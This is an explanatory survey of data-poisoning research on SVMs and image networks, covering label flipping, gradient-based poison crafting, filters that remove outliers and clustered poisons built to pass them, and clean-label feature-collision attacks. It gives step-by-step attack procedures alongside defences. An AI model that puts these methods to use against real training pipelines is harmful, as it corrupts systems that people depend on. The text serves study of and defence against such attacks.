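With the RBF kernel, alfa needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert conclude that it also needs the fewest with a linear kernel, but their own figures are less clear: at this training size, alfa beat the furthest-first strategy on five datasets, tied on one and lost on four. A straight boundary can do little except shift and rotate, so flipping the most obvious points works nearly as well as the best attack anyone had found. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues suggest that a curved boundary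 is easier to bend, and that flips far from it may have little effect.

This contradicted some earlier advice from theorists, who had recommended kernels with bounded values, such as the RBF, because they limit how far a single extreme point can pull the boundary. A label-flipping attacker doesn't need extreme points, because the attack changes only the labels of genuine examples.

The experiments also bear on whether to measure poison as a share of the training set or as a number of examples. With a linear kernel, the share of labels that alfa needed to flip stayed roughly the same as the training set grew. On the acoustic dataset, it was 17.1% of 100 examples and 17.4% of 300. With the RBF kernel the share rose, and on the seismic dataset it went from 4.3% of 100 examples to 9.6% of 300, or from about 4 labels to 29. In both cases, more data made the attack harder because the attacker had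 to flip more labels. But these training sets were too small for the results to be safely extrapolated to millions of examples.

All these attackers know the entire training set, the kernel and the value of $C$, and can flip any label as easily as any other. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues acknowledge this and leave attackers with less knowledge to future work. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, consider such assumptions unrealistic but useful for assessing the worst case. Their attack is simpler than alfa. It flips one label at a time, choosing the flip that most increases the error on a validation set after retraining.

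### Correcting the kernel

Biggio and colleagues also proposed a defence. An SVM's boundary depends on a limited number of training points, and flipping a label does so much damage because it can give a point that had no influence the maximum influence. The defence spreads the influence over more points.

The defender assumes that each label has been flipped independently with probability $\mu$. SVM training uses labels only in pairs, as the product $y_i y_j$ multiplied by the similarity $k(x_i, x_j)$. For two different points, random flipping multiplies the expected value of $y_i y_j$ by $(1 - 2\mu)^2$, which is 0.64 for $\mu = 0.1$. The defender multiplies the similarity between every two different training points by this factor and leaves each point's similarity to itself unchanged. Concentrating weight on a few points is then penalized relatively more, so the trained SVM spreads its weight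 over many points.

The correction helps mainly when $C$ is high. When $C$ is low, the cap on the weights already prevents any one point from having much influence. The defender also has to guess $\mu$, because cross-validation, the usual way to choose such a setting, doesn't work here. In cross-validation, the developer repeatedly holds out part of the training data and checks which setting predicts it best, but the attacker may have flipped the held-out labels too.

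The derivation also assumes that labels are flipped at random, but an attacker chooses which ones to flip. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted ALFA to the corrected SVM, they found that the SVM withstood random label noise but "still greatly suffers from ALFA".

Later researchers solved parts of the underlying problem exactly. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, replaced the victim's training with the equations that any trained SVM must satisfy. This turns the two nested problems into a single mixed-integer linear programme, which existing software can solve exactly if the dataset is small. Their results also cover very wide neural networks, which behave like SVMs with a particular kernel.

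The exact answers show that changing any one prediction is easier than changing all of them at once. On a set of scientific papers linked by citations, an attacker who could flip 20% of the labels could change any single prediction of the networks tested. But the attacker has to choose one set of flips for the whole test set, and whichever set they chose, more than 40% of the predictions would stay the same.

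The method still requires solving an NP-hard problem and can handle only a few hundred labelled examples. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem is easy for an SVM without the constant $b$ if $C$ is small enough, because every training point then gets the same weight, $C$, whatever its label. Retraining on flipped labels therefore doesn't change the weights, and the prediction for an input is a vote of the training labels, each counted according to how similar its training point is to the input.

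Suppose four training points contribute +5, +3, +2 and −4 to the score of some input, for a total of +6. Flipping the label of the first changes its contribution to −5 and the total to −4, so one flip is enough to change the sign. In general, the attacker flips the labels with the largest contributions first until the sign changes, which takes the fewest possible flips. With this method, Mohgaonkar and colleagues guaranteed some correct predictions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, even with 1,000 flipped labels.

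A very small $C$ takes the idea behind the kernel correction to its limit by giving all the points equal influence. This may reduce accuracy on clean data, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy remained competitive.

### Who could really change the labels

Spammers were already flipping labels in 2011. Webmail providers let users vote on whether a message is spam, and learn from the votes. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large provider and found that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from email accounts they had taken over. The false votes let the spammers' machines send spam for longer. The researchers' detection method identified 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

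The practice continued. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview by a Google anti-abuse researcher, Bursztein (2018) describes spammers reporting huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". Spammers made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't report how far these attempts shifted the filter. He recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, comparing every new classifier with the previous one before release, and testing it on a hand-picked set of examples it must classify correctly.

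These spammers had much less choice than the attackers in the SVM papers. They could vote only on mail that reached accounts they controlled, and could not pick the most damaging labels from the whole training set. Their aim was also different, since a spammer wants particular messages delivered and gains little from making the filter wrong about everything.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues gave PDFrate, a website that detects malicious PDF files, as another example of a system that asks its users for labels. Its creator had trained the first classifiers on existing collections, and asked visitors to vote on whether the files they submitted were malicious. The launch post, *Announcing PDFrate Public Service* (2012), explains that good labelled data is often hard for one organisation to compile. Six weeks after the launch, the site had enough submissions and votes to train a "community classifier".

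Anyone could therefore supply both a file and its label. But according to *PDFrate Update* (2012), the creator reviewed many of the interesting submissions and added votes so that the community classifier could include them. The creator might have voted against a false label on a file that caught their attention.

Paid labelling is closest to the theory because the workers label examples that somebody else has supplied. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert had in mind Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where large numbers of people do small tasks for pay, and considered malicious labels inevitable there because quality control is limited. But a worker sees only some of the examples, and would need many accounts or accomplices to control 10% or 20% of a large dataset.

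Whoever runs the source of the data may have more control. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues cite research on "crowdturfing" sites, which pay people to take part in malicious campaigns such as spamming social networks. Researchers use data from these sites to train classifiers that recognise the workers, so a site's administrators could pollute the training data.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, points out that a label flip introduces no strange-looking artifacts, so it is hard to notice by looking only at the examples. Comparing each example with its label makes the flip much easier to notice. The heuristics favour points that the original SVM classified with confidence, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert describe the furthest-first strategy as a malicious labeller giving wrong answers on easy cases. A second labeller is most likely to see the mistake in those same cases.

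## Optimising a single mislabelled point, 2012, and the filters built in reply

A year after their label-flipping paper, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), which studied an attacker who adds a new example instead of relabelling existing ones, and chooses both its content and its label. They considered this more realistic because an attacker can rarely get into an existing training database but can often add data to it. Malware researchers, for instance, collect samples from websites and from decoy machines that anyone can attack.

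The attack works like this:

1. The attacker copies an example of one class and gives it the label of the other, such as an image of a 7 with the label "1".
2. The attacker trains an SVM on the training data plus this example, and measures its hinge loss on a separate validation set.
3. The attacker works out which small change to the example would raise that loss fastest, and makes the change. For an image, this means making some pixels slightly lighter or darker.
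4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising. The label never changes.

This is gradient ascent, which always steps in the steepest uphill direction. Step 3 is the difficult part because this is a bilevel problem. An attacker could change one pixel at a time and retrain, but a 28 by 28 pixel image would need 784 retrainings for every step.

### How the boundary responds to the point

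Biggio and colleagues avoided the retraining by using the conditions that every trained SVM satisfies, which tie each training point's weight $\alpha_i$ to its position:

$$y_i f(x_i) \;\begin{cases} > 1 & \text{if } \alpha_i = 0 \\ = 1 & \text{if } 0 < \alpha_i < C \\ < 1 & \text{if } \alpha_i = C \end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$$

Suppose the attacker moves the poison $x_c$ by a tiny amount. The conditions must still hold for the new SVM. Points that lie beyond the margin or violate it keep the weights they had. Only the constant $b$ and the weights of the points exactly on the edge of the margin can change, and they have to change in a way that keeps those points on the edge. If $S$ is the set of points on the edge and $d$ stands for a small change, then

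$$\sum_{j \in S} y_i y_j\, k(x_i, x_j)\, d\alpha_j + y_i\, db = -\,\alpha_c\, y_i y_c\, dk(x_i, x_c) \quad \text{for every } i \in S, \qquad \sum_{j \in S} y_j\, d\alpha_j = 0$$

The right-hand side of the first equation is the disturbance that the poison causes at point $i$ by moving, and the left-hand side is the adjustment that cancels it. With $m$ points on the edge, there are $m+1$ linear equations and $m+1$ unknowns, which a computer can solve without retraining anything. The solution gives the change in the score $f$ of each validation point, and so the change in the loss:

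$$dL = -\sum_{k:\ \text{loss} > 0} y_k\, df(x_k), \qquad df(x_k) = \sum_{j \in S} y_j\, k(x_j, x_k)\, d\alpha_j + \alpha_c\, y_c\, dk(x_c, x_k) + db$$

In a small example, two training points with label +1 are at (1, 0), two with label −1 are at (−1, 0), and $C = 1$. The boundary of a linear SVM is then the vertical axis. The attacker copies one of the positive points, flips its label to −1, and moves it straight up to $(1, h)$. The four honest points must stay on the edge of the margin, which fixes the horizontal weight at 1 and $b$ at 0. They don't fix the vertical weight, so the poison pulls it to $-h$. The boundary therefore tilts as the poison rises, reaching 45 degrees at $h = 1$. An honest positive example at (1, 2) would be misclassified once $h$ passed 0.5. If the attacker moves the poison a little sideways instead, the weights of the honest points readjust and the boundary stays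 where it is.

The calculation is valid only while no point changes kind, for example from violating the margin to lying on its edge. In the example, the poison reaches the edge at $h = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. As $h$ increases further, the poison's weight drops below $C$, and the vertical weight shrinks to $-2/h$. A jump from $h = 1$ to $h = 2$ would leave the tilt unchanged, although the formula gives a doubling.

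Biggio and colleagues moved the poison in small steps of fixed size and updated the SVM after each one, because it is hard to predict how far the poison can move before some point changes kind. If the poison starts too close to the boundary of the class named by its label, it may move beyond the margin, where its weight is zero and it has no influence for the attack to increase.

They also had to limit how far the poisoned point could move. With a linear kernel, the validation loss can keep rising as the point moves farther away, so the search would never end. In a test on artificial two-dimensional data, they confined the point to a square, and it stopped in a corner. With an RBF kernel, whose effect fades with distance, the point stopped at a peak in the loss inside the square. Gradient ascent finds a local peak, and there may be a higher one elsewhere.

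### One image in a hundred

Biggio and colleagues then attacked linear SVMs that distinguished pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0) from MNIST, a standard image collection. Each SVM trained on 100 images, the attacker had 500 more for validation, and the test sets had about 2,000 images per digit. In the runs they showed, the error was 2–5% with the copied image and its flipped label, and optimising that one image raised the error to 15–20%.

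Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explained in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that each of those runs was the best of five attempts from different starting images. When they averaged over many runs without picking the best, the attacker needed 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error. Results also varied a lot from run to run, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets.

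The attacker in these experiments knows every training image. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov called this assumption generally unrealistic and meant it as a worst case. They suggested that a real attacker could collect and use similar data instead, but the 2014 chapter still left testing this to future work.

The finished poisons looked like blends of two digits. The foot of the 7 straightened towards a 1, the lower part of the 9 grew rounder like an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise that suggested a 0. Each image came to look more like the digit named by its label, although the objective did not require this. The researchers did not ask people how they would label the results. Because the attack began with a wrong label and kept it, it counts as a dirty-label attack.

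The 2012 paper lists the need to control the label as an important practical limitation. In its example, a spam filter takes its labels from users, so an attacker can send any message but can't guarantee how the recipient will label it. The attacker would then need poison that also misleads the labeller, a problem Biggio and colleagues left open.

### Computing backwards through training

Other researchers soon applied the same idea to further classifiers, such as logistic regression. These models all have a convex training loss, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, so the conditions for the optimum are easy to write down. Neural networks lack this property and are also much larger. For a model with $p$ parameters, the standard method solves a system of $p$ linear equations, which takes memory proportional to $p^2$ and time proportional to $p^3$. For a modest image network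 with 450,000 parameters, the system's matrix would have about 200 billion entries. Shortcuts such as influence functions avoid storing the matrix, but they still assume that training has reached an exact optimum, and developers usually stop training a neural network before that.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, dropped the optimum and differentiated the training run itself. Networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small updates:

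$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of parameters after $t$ updates and $\eta$ is the step size. The poison contributes to the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ and so affects every update. To find its total effect, the attacker starts from the last update and works back to the first, keeping two running quantities. One, $d_\theta$, records how the validation loss depends on the parameters at that stage, and the other, $d_x$, adds up how it depends on the poison:

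$$d_x \leftarrow d_x - \eta\, (\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L})\, d_\theta, \qquad d_\theta \leftarrow d_\theta - \eta\, (\nabla_\theta^2 \mathcal{L})\, d_\theta$$

When the attacker reaches the first update, $d_x$ gives the direction in which to move the poison.

The backward pass needs the parameters from every stage of training, and storing them all would take a lot of memory. Back-gradient optimisation instead recomputes them by running each update in reverse. The attacker also stops training early, after 60 to 200 updates in most of these experiments. Even so, every adjustment to a poison requires a new training run and a new backward pass, and the method handles one poison at a time.

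The attack worked well against small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained on 100 emails and added up to 20 poisoned points, each of which began as a copy of an email with its label flipped. When about 15% of the training data was poisoned, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear spam filters and to 25% for a network with ten hidden neurons. Points made for one linear filter worked about as well on the other but did less damage to the network.

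Another experiment used a linear classifier that recognised all ten digits, with 1,000 training images. Less than 6% poisoned data nearly doubled its error. In a separate test, the attacker wanted only to have 8s classified as 3s. Less than 4% poisoned data raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

Adding 10 poisoned images to 1,000 training images of three digits only slightly raised the error of the convolutional network, a type designed for images. The same number raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. The poisoned images made for the network looked the same as the originals, so each was a normal-looking digit with an obviously wrong label.

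*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) dismisses the 2017 attack on neural networks as ineffective because it reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is true of the convolutional network but not of the small network trained on 100 emails. Training set size probably explains part of the difference. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), Lu, Kamath and Yu held the poison at 3% and found that both the 2012 attack and the back-gradient attack weakened as the training set grew. On the full MNIST collection, the back-gradient attack ran for 2,153 hours (about 90 days) and reduced a convolutional network's accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

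Lu and colleagues did better by training a second neural network to produce all the poison at once. With 3% poison, it reduced the accuracy of the same type of network by 1.1 points in 75 hours. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a larger network fell from 95% to 89%. So an attacker who wants to lower a neural network's overall accuracy gets much less for the effort than one who attacks an SVM.

### Removing outliers before training

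The 2012 attack moves its point to wherever it does the most harm, which is often far from the clean data. An obvious defence, called data sanitisation, is therefore to delete the training points that look unusual and train on the rest. Tests against known attacks can't prove that such a filter is safe, because somebody may think of a better attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to calculate the most damage that any attack could do.

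They combined two filters. The sphere filter deletes any point too far from the centre $\mu_y$ of the class that its label names. The slab filter considers only the direction that runs from one class centre to the other, and deletes points that are too far from their own centre along it:

$$\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert \le r_y \qquad\text{and}\qquad |(x - \mu_y)\cdot(\mu_y - \mu_{-y})| \le s_y$$

The thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$ determine how much data the defender throws away. An ordinary-looking 7 mislabelled as a 1 is close to the centre of the 7s but far from the centre of the 1s, so these filters can catch it without anyone looking at the picture.

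Let $F$ be the set of points that pass both filters, $n$ the number of clean training points, and $\varepsilon n$ the number of poisons. For any parameters $\theta$, define

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{clean } (x,y)} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

where $\ell$ is the hinge loss of one example. The second term assumes that every poison sits at the worst point the filters allow. The victim picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so that loss, divided by $n$, cannot exceed $U(\theta)$ for any $\theta$ whatever. The clean part of it is smaller still. Finding a $\theta$ with a low $U(\theta)$ therefore puts a ceiling on the damage.

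The search for a low ceiling also produces an attack. The algorithm repeatedly finds the allowed point on which the current model has the highest loss, adds it to the list of poison points, and adjusts the model to reduce $U$. If the loss these points cause is close to the ceiling, no attack on that dataset can cause much more.

The guarantee assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the filters do not delete so much clean data that the model changes. The method also needs a clean copy of the dataset and a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offered it as a way to test defences at the design stage.

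They began with an idealised defender who knows the true class centres. This defender was safe on two image datasets, the 1s and 7s from MNIST and Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish that an existing network had converted into lists of features. With 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, and the calculated upper limits were 7% and 10%. Text was much easier to attack. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews that a classifier sorts into positive and negative, 3 poisoned points per 100 reviews raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain nearly 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so an attacker has many ways to make poisoned points that pass the filters.

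A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that already includes the poison. With at most 5 poisoned points per 100 clean images, the image datasets remained safe. At 30 per 100, the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish. The attacker puts most of the poison in one place, which drags one class centre sideways. This turns the line between the centres, and the slab with it, so poison that the original slab would have excluded now passes. Barreno and colleagues had analysed a similar weakness in 2006, in a detector whose centre follows the points it accepts.

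### Poison that passes the filters

The same three researchers turned to attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They allowed at most 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones and tested five filters, one at a time, each of which deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class. Two were the sphere and the slab. The third deleted points far from their neighbours, the fourth deleted points that a model fitted badly after a first round of training, and the fifth deleted points that departed from the main directions of variation in the data. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters.

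An attacker can defeat the neighbour filter by clustering the poisoned points. The filter measures the distance from each point to its fifth-nearest neighbour and deletes the points with the largest distances, so a single poisoned point far from the clean data stands out. But if the attacker puts six copies in the same place, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, and all six look more normal than most clean points. Clustering also helps against the filter that removes badly fitted points, because a model that fits one copy fits them all, which reduces its training error more than fitting a single point would. A big enough cluster can even create one of the data's main directions of variation.

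Clustering the poison doesn't weaken the attack. Under the hinge loss, a poison $x$ with label $y$ that violates the margin pulls the SVM's weights in the direction $yx$. The combined pull of ten such poisons from one class is the sum of their positions times $y$, which equals the pull of ten copies placed at their average. If the filter's allowed region is convex, so that it contains every point between any two of its points, it also contains the average. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang proved more generally that, for a two-class SVM behind a fixed convex filter, two distinct poisons, one per class, can achieve whatever any larger set can. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

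Clustering the poisoned points does not get them past the sphere and slab filters, because 3% poison barely moves a class centre. The attacker instead treats each filter as a constraint and searches only among the points it would accept.

The researchers adapted the 2012 gradient method to these rules, but it was slow. Two faster attacks begin by choosing a bad model, called the decoy. The attacker trains it on the clean data plus some test examples with flipped labels, so that it does poorly on the test set but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poison that leads the victim's training to the decoy. Because the decoy's parameters are fixed, the attacker no longer has to predict how training will respond. One attack solves for two points whose combined gradient balances that of the clean data at the decoy. The other repeatedly adds an allowed point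 that the current model fits badly but the decoy fits well.

They tested the attacks on IMDB and on Enron, a spam dataset with 4,137 training emails. These are the results with 3% poison, against whichever filter limited each attack most:

| Attack | Enron error (3% when clean) | IMDB error (12% when clean) | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
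| Decoy, balancing the pull | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Decoy, adding badly fitted points | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

On Enron, 3% is about 124 emails. The image datasets were less affected, as expected from the earlier ceilings. The gradient attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on the 1s and 7s.

These attackers know the clean training data, the test set and the victim's training method, but not which of the five filters the victim will use. Knowing the training method matters a great deal, because the filter for badly fitted points stopped much of the damage when the victim used a different loss function or a cruder training procedure than the attackers assumed. When the victim used the sphere filter, stronger regularisation, which limits how much any single point can influence the model, generally made the error worse because the SVM could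 no longer fit both the clean data and the poison.

The attacker also chooses the labels. In a side experiment, the researchers let the attacker flip labels but not change the examples, and the attack was much weaker. A person reading the poisoned emails might notice that the words don't form sentences or that the label is wrong, but the researchers had in mind datasets too large for anyone to read. Conversely, they pointed out that a clean-label poison may look correct to a human expert and still be a statistical outlier that a filter would delete.

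## Poison Frogs, 2018: altered images that keep their correct labels

An attacker who cannot choose labels needs examples that do damage even when an honest person labels them. Worm and spam writers managed this in the 2000s because they wrote whole messages and could pad them with anything. Photographs leave less room for this because the labeler will see a large change. In 2017 and 2018, researchers showed that changes too small to see can be enough, provided the attacker knows the neural network underlying the victim's classifier.

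### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to explain a model's predictions by finding the training examples most responsible for them. Removing each example and retraining would take far too long, so they estimated the effect with influence functions, a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The same calculation predicts what happens if someone slightly alters a training example. If the attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to one of $n$ training examples, $z$, the loss on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ changes by about

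$$-\frac{1}{n}\; \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top \; H^{-1} \; \bigl[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z)\bigr]\, \delta$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The term in square brackets converts the change in the image into a change in its pull on the model's parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into a shift in the parameters, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and measures how strongly the data as a whole limit the shift. The first gradient converts the shift into a change in the test loss. Koh and Liang point out that this is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 attack on support vector machines, which had to alter its digits visibly.

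Poison Frogs describes an attack on a classifier based on Inception v3, a large image network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Every layer stayed fixed except the last, which was trained on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. The fixed layers act as a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer is a linear classifier that uses those features to decide between dog and fish. Reusing a network this way is a form of transfer learning, which developers often rely on when they have little data of their own.

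The attack ran for 100 rounds per target and left all labels unchanged. In each round, Koh and Liang calculated which way to change every pixel of a training image to raise the loss on the target, moved the pixels slightly in that direction, cut back any change large enough to see, and retrained the last layer. The original model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering one training image per target made the model misclassify 57% of those 591. Altering two raised the figure to 77%, and altering ten worked on all but one.

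Each of these attacks had a single target, but one altered picture also made the model misclassify 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog. That picture showed both a dog and a fish, and it was the training image the model had been least confident about.

It is unclear how small the changes were. Koh and Liang say that the altered images had the same 8-bit representation as the originals. If this is literally true, saving them as ordinary 8-bit image files would erase the attack. Later researchers describe the limit as 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of such files. Either way, the pixels moved by less than 1% of the average distance between an image and the centre of its class, while the features moved by about the same as the equivalent average distance in feature space.

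### The threat model and its name

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) designed an attack that aims directly at that movement in the features. The attacker supplies images, and someone else labels them correctly. The attacker wants the trained classifier to put one test image, the target, into a class the attacker chooses, but can't alter the target. For example, a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email can't edit that email.

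Like other targeted attacks, this one leaves accuracy on other inputs almost unchanged, so defences that check for a drop in accuracy, such as RONI, miss it. The attacker doesn't know the training data but knows the feature extractor and its parameters. Shafahi and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because many developers use the same published networks. An attacker who controlled the labels could simply add the target image to the training set under the wrong label.

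They presented this as a new type of attack and named it "clean-label" because "a certified authority", not the attacker, labels the poison. The phrase may be slightly older, because *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, a paper from the same year with two of the same researchers, also requires poisons to have "clean labels". According to Shafahi and colleagues, that paper's attack on neural networks needs poison to fill at least 12.5% of every small batch of training examples, while theirs needs less than 0.1% of the data.

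Theorists had studied the same restriction a year earlier. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017) describe an adversary who may replace each training example with probability $p$, but only with a correctly labelled one. They call such noise "mistake-free", and the attack "defensible", because the adversary can always claim that the example came from the honest source. They prove that this adversary can make any learner more likely to err on a chosen test example if the learner already had some chance of erring on it.

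Raising the overall error is harder. If some rule in the class being learned fits the data perfectly, a learner that could succeed without the attack can still succeed for any $p$ below 1. An adversary using wrong labels needs only about half the examples to make two-class data useless. The protection depends on chance deciding which examples the adversary may replace. Mahloujifar and colleagues also proved that, even with correct labels, learning can become impossible when the adversary sees the examples first and chooses which ones to replace.

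### Feature collision

To misclassify an aeroplane as a frog, Shafahi and colleagues start with an ordinary picture of a frog, the base image $b$. They look for a picture $p$ that resembles the frog in its pixels and the aeroplane, the target $t$, in its features:

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the feature extractor. The first term measures how far the picture's features are from the target's, and the second measures how far its pixels are from the base image's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the picture closer to the frog, at the cost of a less exact match in the features. The algorithm works as follows:

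1. It starts from the base image.
2. It changes the pixels by a small step of size $\lambda$ in the direction that most quickly brings the features closer to the target's. Call the result $\hat{x}$.
3. It pulls the result back towards the base image by setting $x = (\hat{x} + \lambda\beta b)/(1 + \lambda\beta)$. If $\lambda\beta$ is 0.25, for example, the new picture is 80% $\hat{x}$ and 20% $b$.
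4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the features are close enough or it reaches a set number of rounds.

A feature collision avoids most of the difficulty of the bilevel problem because the attacker never has to simulate the victim's training. The attacker needs only the feature extractor, the target and a base image, whereas Koh and Liang needed the victim's training set and retrained the classifier in every round.

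The poison looks like a frog, so an honest labeller calls it a frog, but its features are those of an aeroplane, so a classifier trained on clean data would get it wrong. Training on the poison moves the boundary until the poison is on the frog side. The target, an aeroplane image with almost identical features, is not in the training set, so training does nothing to keep it on the aeroplane side. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the scores of the two images differ by at most $\lVert w \rVert$ times the distance between their features. If the poison's score is on the frog side by more than that amount, the target is classified as a frog too.

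A simplified case shows why the change can be invisible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1, and a feature adds up all the values with weights of +1 or −1. If the base is 30 lower than the target on this feature, the attacker can close the gap by raising every value with weight +1 and lowering every value with weight −1 by 30/3,072, or about 0.01. That is about 2.5 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale for pixel values. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the feature by about 0.5.

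Real extractors are not linear, and the attacker has to match hundreds or thousands of features at once. But larger images have more pixels to alter, and Shafahi and colleagues found that higher-resolution base images needed fewer rounds.

### One poison against a fixed extractor

The first experiment used the same network as Koh and Liang's and the same task, telling dogs from fish. Shafahi and colleagues added one poison image to 1,800 clean training images, retrained the last layer and checked how the network classified the target. They did this for 1,099 different targets, and the attack succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on other test images, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 points in the worst case.

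The attack also succeeded every time with pixel changes limited to 2 steps out of 255, so these poisoned images looked clean. One poisoned image rotated the classifier's decision boundary by 23 degrees on average.

Shafahi and colleagues compare their 100% success rate with Koh and Liang's 57%. The attacks differed slightly, since Koh and Liang altered an image already in the training set, while Shafahi and colleagues added a new one. The victim model was also unusually easy to poison. Its last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every label exactly, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues say that a perfect success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning. When they added 900 cat images as a third class, all 100 attacks they tried still succeeded, because the extra class also added weights.

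### Retraining the whole network

The attack is much harder if the feature extractor is also retrained. In the second experiment, the victim was a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include frogs and aeroplanes. All its layers were then trained for another ten passes over the data, with poison included.

A single poison image failed. Training corrected the early layers that had given the frog an aeroplane's features, rather than moving the boundary. The image's features moved back among those of the other frogs, and the model still classified the target as an aeroplane.

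Shafahi and colleagues therefore made it harder for training to separate the poisons from the target. They laid a copy of the target over each base image, usually at 30% opacity, before optimising it. They also made about 50 poisons from different base images, so that training would have to find features that distinguish the target from all of them. With 50 poisons, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. It succeeded 70% of the time against the 50 aeroplanes the network had been least confident about, compared with 53% for randomly chosen aeroplanes. In tests on one aeroplane, the attack failed if they left out the overlay or the optimisation, or if they made all the poisons from the same base image.

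Overlaying the target at 30% opacity changes a pixel by 30 steps where the two pictures differ by 100, far more than in the first experiment. Shafahi and colleagues judged the overlay hard to recognise at 30% and noticeable at 50%. They thought the dogs with a faint bird looked better than the frogs with a faint aeroplane, which "do not always look clean", but that a labeller who doesn't know the target would probably still miss the overlay. A poisoned frog image is strictly clean-label if the labeller still calls it a frog, but someone checking image quality might throw it out.

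In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reproduced several attacks and showed a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable. This can happen because the second term of the attack's objective discourages large changes but doesn't forbid them. The attack on the small CIFAR-10 network succeeded 92% of the time in their tests. When they limited the change to 8 steps out of 255, which rules out a 30% overlay, success fell to 7%. It fell to 4% when they kept the original settings but replaced the victim with ResNet-18, a more widely used network. Flipping the target image horizontally also reduced success to 7%, so an attacker who wants to hide a real car would have to predict the exact photograph.

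Software can also catch such a poison, because a frog image with an aeroplane's features is labelled differently from the aeroplane images it resembles in those features. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built a filter that deletes a training image if its label is not the most common one among the images with the closest features. In tests on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and none of the attacks succeeded.

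### When the attacker doesn't know the extractor

Feature collision depends on knowing the victim's feature extractor. An attacker can make a poison's features match the target's on a surrogate model, but another network computes different features and may place the two images far apart. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried making the poisons collide with the target on many surrogates at once. Each poison then has to match so many features that parts of the target start to show in it. In one attempt to get a fish classified as a hook, a fish's tail appeared in one of the poisoned hook images, and almost a whole fish in another.

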